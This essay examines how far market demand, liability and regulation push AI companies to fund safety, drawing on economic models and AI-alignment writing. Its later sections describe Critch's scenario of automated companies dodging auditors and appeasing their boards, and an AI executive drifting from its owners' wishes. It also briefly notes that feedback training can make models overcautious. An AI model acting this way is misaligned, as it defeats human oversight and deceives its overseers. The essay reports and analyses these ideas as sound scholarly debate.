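# Which AI risks competitive markets address and which they leave unaddressed

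## Who is harmed, who pays, and what a company gains from safety

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems spend money on making them safe, partly because customers reward it. A business will pay more for a chatbot that works reliably, follows instructions and does not insult its users. The reward is weaker or missing when the person at risk neither bought nor used the system. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much protection the market fails to provide and what else could provide it.

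OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. Brakes protect the passengers as well as anyone crossing the road. Some cars also have bonnets (hoods, in American English) that spring up when the car hits a pedestrian, which opens a gap above the engine and softens the impact on the pedestrian's head. Buyers have less reason to pay for this feature because it protects only the pedestrian.

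The American car market partly fits this pattern. *Review of Literature Addressing Vehicle Pedestrian Safety Market Trends* (McQuistion and Flanders, 2025), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, found no pop-up bonnet on any of the country's best-selling models. The 2022 Honda Civic had one in Europe but not in the United States. Automatic braking for pedestrians, which also spares the driver a collision, was available on all but one of the 40 best-sellers of model year 2022.

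However, the missing bonnets may reflect what American raters measured as much as what buyers wanted. An American insurers' institute began rating pedestrian braking in 2019 but did not rate bonnets in the same way. The US government's star ratings have historically covered mostly occupant safety, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), which added a pedestrian test that NHTSA (2025) then postponed by one model year. European law, by contrast, has required head-impact tests on new types of car since 2005. NHTSA estimates that a proposed standard for head-to-bonnet impacts would save 67 lives a year.

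Market-supplied safety is safety that a company provides because customers will buy more of its product or pay more for it. Non-market safety is protection against harms for which no buyer or seller pays, so sales alone give a company no reason to provide it. Brakes are a shared measure, since they protect both customers and other people. The pop-up bonnet is an outsider-only measure, since it does nothing for the customer, and some outsider-only measures leave the customer worse off.

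### Where the harm can fall

Customer-borne harm falls on the people who buy or use a product. AI often has two layers of customers, because a downstream firm pays to build its own service on a provider's general model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice when a traveller asks about cancelling a booking. The traveller may lose money, and the agency loses some of its reputation. Each can complain to a supplier that wants to keep their business.

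An outsider is someone harmed by an AI product that they did not buy, use or sell. For example, courts in some places use software to assess defendants before trial, and the defendants cannot choose a different product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) observes that a bias in this software is more likely to hurt the defendant than the institution that bought it.

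Other harms are systemic, meaning they arise from many AI systems or users together and nobody can trace them to one product. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, mention declining trust in what people read online. Each synthetic article or fake review adds a little to the problem, and no single company could solve it by withdrawing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that under present law, developers would probably escape liability for various accidents that arise from interactions among many AI agents, because causation is hard to attribute.

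*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the more familiar categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about rather than by who bears it. Harms in the same category can therefore fall on different people. A malfunction can destroy an afternoon of a customer's work, or it can black out a city if the system runs the power grid. Askell and colleagues note that a very large disaster would hurt the company and its customers as well as outsiders, so the company has some reason to prevent it, though it may still give the risk too little weight.

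An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on outsiders and is not reflected in the price. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The neighbours could in principle pay the factory to install filters, just as customers pay for better goods, but there are many of them and they cannot make one another contribute. When a technology is new, many of the people at risk also don't learn of the danger until it reaches them.

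Knowledge about safety is close to a public good, which is something people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Once a company publishes a technique for finding dangerous flaws in its models, rivals can adopt it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts underinvestment in safety research because the costs are high and come early, while much of the benefit goes to others. This shortfall hurts customers as well as outsiders, because the missing research might have protected either group.

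### The company's sum and society's

A company with no legal duty to its customers may still protect them, because informed buyers count expected losses as part of a product's price. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example that can be applied to water heaters. A heater costs 10 to make, and if its maker takes no care, the average buyer can expect 9 in losses from ruptures. Care costs the maker 2 and reduces the expected loss to 3. A careless firm can sell at 10, but an informed buyer adds the expected loss and sees a full price of 19. A careful firm sells at 12, for a full price of 15. Informed buyers therefore choose the careful firm, even with no court or inspector involved.

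This result depends on the buyer knowing the 9 and the 3. If buyers cannot tell one firm's heaters from another's, the careful firm has to ask 12 for a heater that looks identical to one priced at 10. Shavell concludes that no firm will then take care unless the law makes it pay for accidents. Buyers who cannot observe safety cannot pay for it, so this problem of hidden information leaves even customers unprotected.

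The buyer's knowledge does not help strangers to the firm, such as people living beside a road where a petrol tanker might explode, because the expected damage to their houses is not part of anyone's full price. In Shavell's basic model, injurers who face no liability take no care, because care costs them something and brings them no benefit.

The general rule fits in two lines. Let *x* be what a company spends on safety, *C(x)* the expected harm to customers at that level of spending, and *O(x)* the expected harm to outsiders, where expected harm means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The company picks the *x* that makes the first sum smallest, while society would want the second as small as possible:

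- company: *x + C(x)*
- society: *x + C(x) + O(x)*

A company adds safety measures until the next one would cost as much as customers would pay to avoid the harm it prevents. The best level of safety for society is set the same way, but counts all the harm prevented. Some risks are not worth removing under either rule. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected losses from 15 to 10, while high care costs 3 more and cuts them only to 8. Moving to high care would therefore spend 3 to save 2, which would be wasteful even if the company cared about everyone equally.

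An invented example shows how much the two sums can differ. An AI product creates $100m of expected harm to its customers and $300m to outsiders. Each safety measure costs $20m and halves the remaining harm. The table shows what each successive measure would save, in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost | Saved for customers | Saved for outsiders | Saved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
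| 2nd | 20 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 3rd | 20 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 4th | 20 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 5th | 20 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 |

When every measure is shared, the company decides what to buy from the customers' column. It buys the first measure, because customers will pay $50m for it, and the second, for which they will pay $25m. It stops there because the third would cost $20m and bring in only $12.5m. This leaves $100m of harm, $25m to customers and $75m to outsiders. Based on the last column, society would buy four measures, leaving $25m of harm.

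The measures the company took to protect customers also reduced the harm to outsiders, from $300m to $75m. The two measures it declined would have cost $40m and prevented $75m of harm, so society loses a net $35m. How many worthwhile measures the company declines depends on how the harm is divided. Customers bear a quarter of it, so the company gains only a quarter of each measure's value to society. Because each measure halves the remaining harm, it also halves the value of the next one, so the company stops two measures too early. If outsiders bore $700m of harm at the start instead of $300m, the company would still buy two measures, but society would want five.

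Suppose instead that some measures protect only customers and others protect only outsiders. The company still buys two measures for its customers but none for outsiders, who still suffer $300m of harm. For society as a whole, three outsider-only measures would be worth buying, because they would cost $60m and reduce that harm to $37.5m. A fourth would prevent another $18.75m of harm, which is less than it would cost. The net loss from not buying the three measures is $202.5m, nearly six times the loss in the shared case, although the dangers, the prices and the company's motives are the same. The company would refuse even a free outsider-only measure if it irritated customers.

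The example rests on strong assumptions. Customers know exactly how much harm each measure prevents and will pay that amount to avoid it. No court makes the company pay for harm it does to anyone. Neither the company nor its customers give any weight to outsiders. Askell and colleagues make a similar assumption for much of their paper, treating companies as if they sought only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. They use it as a kind of worst case, since the other motives of founders, investors and staff mostly push towards more care. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can become self-fulfilling.

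### Two meanings of "harmless"

Developers commonly train chatbots to be harmless, which can mean two different things. The first is not injuring or embarrassing the customer, for instance by giving a wrong dose of medicine or swearing at a shopper, and customers want this. The second is refusing to help a customer injure someone else, for instance by writing a letter designed to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. A customer who asks for that letter wants the chatbot to write it.

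Tsoy lists avoiding toxic language and unqualified advice under the same heading as refusing to assist with misconduct. This makes sense for engineers, because the same methods of further training and data collection can improve all three. But the difference matters for the economics. In Tsoy's model, the costs of unsafe behaviour reach a downstream firm as lost reputation or regulatory penalties, so a swindled pensioner's loss would enter the firm's accounts only if her case led to one or the other. Tsoy also restricts the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so its results about how much safety companies buy do not apply to the largest harms.

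It also matters who the customer is. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has good reason to want it to refuse a stranger's request for a phishing email, since the page carries the bank's name. The refusal protects the bank, which is the paying customer, from one of its own users. A person who pays for a subscription and works alone has no such reason. A related distinction is between direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, and social alignment, in which it takes into account everyone its conduct affects.

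Facial recognition is an older case where the customer may want the harmful use. Microsoft warned in 2018 that buyers could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards. Askell and colleagues attribute this request to cost. Without liability or regulation, safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in, even if it would prefer to build a system nobody can misuse.

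### The three usual incentives

Askell and colleagues describe three standard pressures on companies to make safe products: market demand, liability law and regulation. Market demand works through prices and through the loss of reputation after an accident. Liability makes a company pay the people it has hurt. Regulation sets requirements in advance or punishes companies that ignore them. In mature industries the three reinforce one another. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that the three pressures have already moved much of the cost of failure onto the companies.

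They expected market forces, liability and regulation all to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to judge safety if some failures are irreversible. Companies may also misjudge their systems and underspend on safety in good faith. Liability law works poorly for diffuse harms, for losses too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and for harms to future generations, who cannot sue. Regulators have to understand a fast-moving technology, and companies can relocate to escape them.

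That was in 2019, when hardly any regulation was aimed at AI. This has changed somewhat. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements, but most such efforts remained voluntary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that they assigned primary responsibility for nearly all risks jointly to the leading developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper also argues, drawing on earlier literature, that market forces alone are unlikely to correct AI's externalities in labour markets, competition and political discourse, but the experts' ratings do not test this argument.

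Most people in this debate accept the arithmetic above. They part over four questions about which version of it describes AI.

- Can buyers judge safety? If customers in the example saw nothing, they would pay for nothing, and the full $400m of harm would stand.
- Are the measures shared? The same $300m threat to outsiders shrinks to $75m or stays whole, depending on the answer.
- What does rivalry do? Competition drives the careless firm out of Shavell's heater market. A race to release first, on the other hand, makes every month of testing more expensive. If delay raised the cost of a shared measure from $20m to $30m, the company would buy only one, and $200m of harm would remain.
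- Can anyone charge outsiders' losses back to the company? If a court or a tax collector could bill it for the whole of *O(x)*, the company's sum would become society's, and it would buy the four shared measures or the three outsider-only ones for its own sake. That requires somebody to know what the harm was and who caused it, and a company with enough money to pay.

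## The case that buyers make AI companies supply safety

Optimists about the market argue that buyers need AI they can rely on. A law firm can't use a model that invents court rulings, a hospital can't use one that leaks patients' records, and nobody gives real work to an AI agent that ignores instructions. To sell AI for serious purposes, a company has to make its systems do what people intend, which is roughly what researchers mean by alignment. Optimists conclude that companies seeking profit will fund much of the alignment work the world needs.

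Haydn Belfield, then at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, made this argument in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Belfield noted that OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the release. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

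Belfield contrasts this with products that failed. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because it was making racist remarks. In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a language model that made up academic papers, after three days. A company earns nothing from a product that is offline, and ChatGPT passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down.

These cases show that some failures lead a company to withdraw its product within days. They are weaker evidence that safety explains which companies succeed. Belfield himself says that ChatGPT also had a good interface and spread by word of mouth. The two GPT-4 figures also measure different things. Accuracy helps every user, while refusing disallowed requests benefits OpenAI mainly through its reputation.

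Belfield's list of Meta's mistakes includes one that was likely to harm people other than the model's users. In February 2023 the company released the weights (trained parameters) of its LLaMA model. They spread to the message board 4chan, where Belfield expected people to use them to produce disinformation and hate, and Meta could not recall the copies.

### Safety work that pays for itself

The optimists' best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A raw language model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers hired people to write good answers and rank the model's outputs, then trained the model to copy the written answers and produce the kind of output that people ranked highly. For GPT-4, Belfield writes, OpenAI added an automated classifier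 that checked outputs against written rules and rewarded the model for refusing or answering appropriately. This training made the model more useful to customers and less likely to embarrass the company.

Writers on AI safety call such work an alignment windfall if it helps with alignment and also raises the company's profit, usually within a year or so. The opposite is an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned as well as useful. Training on human feedback is mostly a windfall, but Belfield notes that it can also make a model overcautious, which is a small tax. Tools for examining the inside of a neural network may be another windfall, because they help engineers find faults in a product and might also reveal deception. Stopping an AI system from acquiring resources and influence could be a tax if systems that acquire them earn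 more in the short run.

Even a shared measure can be a tax. In the $400m example above, the two shared measures that the company bought were windfalls. The third was a tax because it cost $20m and would have brought in only $12.5m. If researchers found a way to do the same job for $12m, the company would buy it voluntarily, sparing customers and outsiders another $50m of harm in total. Optimists therefore want more research into making safety cheaper or more useful to buyers. Companies also need to know about these methods, and a young company that plans only a few months ahead may never look for the best ones.

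Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, observe that alignment work matters both commercially and for safety, and suggest that governments and others acting in the public interest support the part that reduces accidents or misuse. A public grant may add little, though, where customers already pay for work that also improves safety.

### Alignment as a condition of deployment

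Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) extends the argument from chatbots to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Aschenbrenner argues that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on deployment, so a company might have a powerful enough system but be unable to release it. He asks whether anyone could deploy a future GPT-7 across the economy without being sure that it would obey the law. Current methods depend on people judging a model's outputs, and people can't reliably judge 100,000 lines of code they don't understand. A company that wants to sell such a system would have to invent better methods first.

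Aschenbrenner says that solving alignment would be enormously valuable even if poor alignment blocked deployment in only half of all possible futures. If a blocked release would cost a company $100bn, a solution would be worth $50bn to it on average at those odds, far more than any laboratory needs to justify a large research programme.

However, much of the pressure Aschenbrenner describes comes from people who aren't customers. He expects newspapers, employees, company boards and national security officials to object to a system that might be dangerous. He compares this to covid, when most Americans were paying little attention in February 2020 and the country was in lockdown a few weeks later. He thinks the reaction to AGI will be clumsy but strong enough to stop releases. A regulator's ban and a customer's refusal to buy both deprive the company of revenue, but only the refusal is an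 example of the market supplying safety. If the public reaction is weak or comes after release, buyers would have to supply the pressure alone.

Aschenbrenner also wonders whether companies would keep valuable alignment methods secret. Secrecy would weaken one cause of underinvestment, since rivals could no longer copy a discovery for free. But it would also leave rivals' systems without that protection, and those systems might harm outsiders.

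People sometimes discuss these hopes under the name "alignment by default", which covers three claims of different strength:

- Ordinary training methods will produce aligned systems without any special techniques.
- Ordinary methods may fall short, but companies competing to sell reliable products will develop whatever is missing.
- Companies may fall short too, but familiar government tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits will close the gap.

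Only the second claim rests on the market. Belfield and Aschenbrenner both combine it with the third. Belfield, for example, expected European and American rules to require safety testing soon. The success of human feedback supports the market claim for failures that customers notice and companies survive, such as Tay, which Microsoft could withdraw before trying again. The record of chatbots provides much less evidence about a system whose first serious failure is irreversible, or one that buyers wrongly believe is safe.

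### What business buyers choose

If the optimists are right, businesses should be choosing AI suppliers partly on reliability and security. The recent evidence comes largely from coverage of one seller, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as a cautious developer. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that a focus on safety is helping the company win over big business and that many companies prefer Claude to OpenAI's products. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued at a WIRED event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" and reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude.

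Amodei is probably right about safety that protects the customer. But no one asks for a slower or less capable product either. The number of users also doesn't show how many chose Claude for its security and how many for the quality of its code. Separating these motives would require evidence that buyers pay more, or accept less capability, for a safer model.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that lack of trust is the primary barrier to better adoption of AI (testimony published on openparliament.ca). If so, a company that made its systems dependable would attract many customers. Aguirre also complained that developers build one system to do everything and replace people, when they could build and test tools for particular jobs. That suggests demand for reliability has so far had little effect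 on what the industry builds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competes can push other companies into a "race to the top" on safety. For that to happen through sales, rivals would have to lose customers to a more careful company and copy its precautions to win them back. Yet Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) covers his difficulty in balancing safety with commercial pressure. The two would rarely conflict if customers paid in full for every worthwhile precaution.

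### A model of who pays for safety training

Tsoy works out the optimists' argument mathematically for one model provider and several competing downstream firms, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, so the provider's only reason to invest in safety is that they will pay higher fees for a safer model. Decisions follow in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
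2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

At the third step, a firm weighs the cost of more training against the accidents it would prevent. If *k* is the total amount of safety training behind the firm's product, accidents reduce its profit by *bA/k^β*, while the training costs *λk*. The firm makes the sum of the two as small as possible, which gives it a target:

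*k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

- *k* is the target, measured in training examples. It includes the provider's contribution.
- *b* is the accident cost, per unit the firm sells, that more training could reduce.
- *A* is the amount of profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one.
- *λ* (lambda) is the price of one more training example.
- *β* (beta) describes how quickly accidents decline as training increases. When it is 1, doubling the examples halves the accidents.

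When *β* is 1, the target is the square root of *bA/λ*, so quadrupling the cost of an accident doubles the target. The invented figures below show why, assuming that each example costs $10 and that a firm with 10,000 examples loses $100,000 to accidents. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Examples | Training cost | Accident losses | Total | Total if accidents cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
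| 5,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 400 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 25 | 425 | 500 |

When each accident costs four times as much, the cheapest choice rises from 10,000 examples to 20,000, and accidents become half as frequent. Safety increases with the cost of accidents, but less than proportionally.

The provider's training counts towards the firm's target of 10,000 examples, though the firm's own data suit its product better. If the provider's training is worth 6,000 of the firm's own examples, the firm adds 4,000. If the provider raises its contribution to 8,000, the firm adds only 2,000, and the product is as safe as before. The total rises only if the provider contributes more than 10,000, in which case the firm adds nothing.

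The provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Its training benefits every firm, but it negotiates with each one after spending the money and captures only part of that firm's gain. Suppose that firms pay by subscription, that the provider captures half of each gain, and that quadrupling its data doubles their value for the firms' tasks. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still add their own. The firms would be better off paying it jointly to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. While the firms continue to train, they make up the shortfall at greater expense and the final product is no less safe, but if the provider does all the training, its underinvestment can make the product less safe.

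### More rivals, more safety?

Tsoy finds that competing downstream firms have the opposite tendency, generally investing more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but part of that gain is its rivals' loss. With ten firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and *β* equal to 1, each firm's target is twice the level that would maximise their joint profit.

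Adding competitors does not always make products safer. In the same example, moving from two firms to ten reduces each firm's target by a third, because each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. The provider's own investment becomes more worthwhile as firms are added, because more customers benefit from the same training. Once there are enough firms, the provider does all the safety training itself and the total starts to rise again. Making the firms' products more alike can also lower their targets at first and raise them later. With two firms, the targets start to rise when the products are two-thirds of the way to identical.

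Competition among providers matters less in Tsoy's analysis. If firms find it costly to switch providers, a rival provider strengthens their bargaining position, which lowers fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also strengthen the firms' position. But a firm that uses one has to do all the additional safety training itself, and Tsoy finds that the total amount of this training is then generally lower. The analysis doesn't include a race to release first, which could change what providers choose.

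Firms can invest more in safety than the industry would like and still invest too little. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds the industry's profit to consumers' benefit from the products, but leaves out the harm consumers suffer from accidents. By this measure, the ten firms in the example invest only about 3% more than the best level, and when only two firms compete, they always invest less than it. In an appendix, Tsoy includes consumer harm, which can raise or lower the best level of investment. It can lower it because a safer model cuts costs and increases sales, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent. Neither measure includes harm to outsiders.

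Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive its competitors out of the market, and that the penalty for lacking extra safety training is not severe. The firms are identical, and the results depend on particular formulas for demand and costs. These simplifications are reasonable for travel agencies with unreliable chatbots, but they would not suit an industry that AI is rapidly transforming or an accident that could bankrupt the firm.

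Tsoy's model also makes the less obvious assumption that safety training brings the AI's behaviour closer to whatever costs the firm least, so more safety data never makes the AI less useful. With unlimited training, a chatbot would do exactly what minimised the firm's costs, and it would protect a stranger only as far as harming that stranger cost the firm something.

A shared measure can still provide a great deal of protection. Suppose training prevents accidents that hurt both customers and outsiders, and the firm pays for a quarter of the harm. With *β* equal to 1, the firm aims for half the training it would choose if it paid for all the harm, and outsiders suffer twice as many accidents. They are still much safer than if the firm had done no training. The same formula gives a different result for a measure that protects only outsiders. Tsoy shows that when a model has several safety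 properties, each with its own accident cost, firms decide on each one separately. If failures of one property cost the firm nothing, *b* is zero for that property and so is the firm's target, however many rivals it has.

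## The case that the market protects customers and stops there

Some researchers accept much of the optimists' case but still expect markets to leave some risks unaddressed. They think companies will get good at building AI that does what its owner wants, because owners pay for that. They see much less commercial reason to build AI that takes other people into account, or to ensure that systems with different owners interact without conflict. If they are right, a chatbot that is reliable for its users is weak evidence that AI is safe for everyone else.

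### Whose goals the system serves

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which serves an AI system's operator, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone affected. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though in practice these may be different parties.

They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds software to screen job applications. He doesn't want it to discriminate, so he leaves applicants' race out of the training data. But the software picks up clues to race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted got what he was trying to avoid. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people on the site. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but leaves it running.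 The system did the job Mark gave it, so direct alignment succeeded, but the polarisation it caused was a failure of social alignment.

In another version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark. Korinek and Balwit then count the same harm from the same software as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. He would also pay for a better system, whereas if he were indifferent, he would need pressure from users, advertisers or the law.

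Direct alignment can therefore protect outsiders when the operator cares about them. The applicants Ted's software rejects never bought it, but they would benefit if he paid someone to fix it. Korinek and Balwit note that the two kinds of alignment would coincide if the operator were perfectly altruistic. They also see a danger in relying on such an operator, because an altruist who is wrong about what society wants, and whom no democratic process can correct, is in effect a dictator.

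An operator has to work out a goal, convey it to the system and get the system to act on it. Any of these steps can go wrong. In another of their examples, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, who is listed as "Jonathan". The phone calls his boss instead and wakes him up. A phone company has good reason to prevent such mistakes. Social alignment involves the same steps, but there is no single person whose goal the system could adopt. Majority votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no rule for combining people's preferences can always avoid such problems unless one person dictates the result.

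Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a weaker standard. A socially aligned system must respect preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as saving lives, but it may put some people out of work if society would judge the benefits worth it.

A company can ask its customers what they want and charge them for it, but it has no comparable way to find out what society wants, let alone charge for it. Korinek and Balwit want governance to fill this gap by enforcing existing norms and creating new ones for harms that were not possible before AI.

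### What industry will pay for

Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then in Montreal, had approached the problem from a different direction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort 29 directions for technical research by how many people delegate work to how many AI systems:

- **Single/single:** one person relies on one system, such as a driver and her car.
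- **Single/multi:** one owner runs a fleet of systems.
- **Multi/single:** many people share one system, for example to allocate school places.
- **Multi/multi:** many people with different aims each rely on their own systems, which then have to deal with one another.

An institution counts as one person here if it has a single goal, such as profit. Critch and Krueger are concerned about human extinction. Quoting an earlier paper by Jason Matheny, they describe this danger as a market failure because someone who pays to reduce it gets no perceptible benefit.

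In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch predicted that industry would not neglect aligning one system with one customer, because doing so is so profitable. He could not imagine Uber, Google or Amazon forgetting that their products had to cope with changing conditions. He expected industry to neglect work that is "both hard and not profitable".

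He expected commercial incentives to address more problems over time. In 2020 he saw no technology company decisively beating its rivals because it had better tools for looking inside its models, but he thought such tools would be in high demand within ten years. He hoped that fairness and accountability would become profitable too. That would still leave problems such as how Uber's and Waymo's cars should interact on the road. A national regulator could set rules for those cars, but no regulator can set them for every AI system in the world.

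In a follow-up essay that November, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch gave ten research fields scores out of ten for how neglected they were and how much they might help prevent extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table shows seven of the fields.

| Field | Neglect in 2015 | In 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
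| Learning people's preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Training many AI agents together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Making AI reasoning interpretable | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Reducing side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Preference learning scores low on neglect because advertisers and product designers need it. Companies also want fleets of machines that work together, so Critch expected them to pay for research on training many agents at once. Having many AI systems does not seem to discourage investment if one owner benefits from them all.

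The number of people and systems involved is only a rough guide to which research industry will fund. It matters more whether someone who pays for the work benefits from it. Critch rated interpretability among the most helpful fields, yet expected companies to fund it because their own engineers need to understand what they are building. He expected work on reducing side effects to remain fairly neglected, even though it can involve just one user and one system.

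Critch compares the remaining danger to air pollution, which many people add to and nobody wants. He also describes a patient who receives a large bill because nobody got the insurer's approval for an appointment. The doctor, the receptionist, the insurer and the patient could each have caught the mistake, and none of them wanted it.

Tiny risks can also add up without any customer noticing. If using an AI system once carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, a customer might reasonably ignore it. But if a million customers each use the system once, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Critch calculates that each of a million operations must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be even 55% sure that all of them will be safe.

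He thinks researchers can help by preparing for what he calls governance demand, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can dismiss such a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but will find that harder if computer scientists have already published them. He also thinks progress on ordinary alignment could make matters worse by speeding up the release of powerful systems and leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

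### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which competition among automated companies kills everyone. It begins with rival technology firms selling AI "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly every company automates, and some replace even their chief executive.

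In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone outside their group, called the production web. Most of them replace all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and people have plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and machines don't.

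Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with governments demanding detailed reports while business moves to countries with looser rules, and both versions end the same way as the first. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. Aligning or shutting down one company might achieve as little as distracting one walker, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure and find better ways for companies to cooperate.

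The customers in this story get a good deal until almost the end. Critch thinks this would also make it difficult to sue the companies, because the legal system relies on consumer welfare as a guide in antitrust cases. That step is less convincing than the others, because a company that drained a city's reservoir would face claims outside antitrust law, however cheap its products were.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training on human feedback described earlier, challenged the story in the discussion beneath it. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and invest as fast as its rivals, but would do so on behalf of people who wanted to go on living. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work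 as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the story was dangerous only to the extent that they were misaligned.

He also doubted that caring for people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of its income, while one investor saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is only about a third.

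Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition would reduce it. An automated chief executive would at first meet its board regularly to check that it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the system to hold fewer. The system might warn that this would make its decisions less faithful to the board's wishes, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards would fail to reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies whose systems each follow instructions well. Christiano would not call such systems aligned, because a system can keep its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want.

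An invented example shows the conditions under which Critch's argument holds. Ten companies each have an AI chief executive that pauses for reviews with its board. A company that drops its reviews takes $10m of business from the other nine, but its hasty decisions also do $20m of environmental damage, costing the owners of all ten companies $2m each. Dropping the reviews therefore makes any one company's owners $8m better off, whatever the others do. If all ten drop them, the gains in business cancel out and each company's owners end up $20m worse off than at the start. An AI chief executive that served its owners perfectly could explain all this and still recommend dropping the reviews, unless it could arrange an agreement with the other companies.

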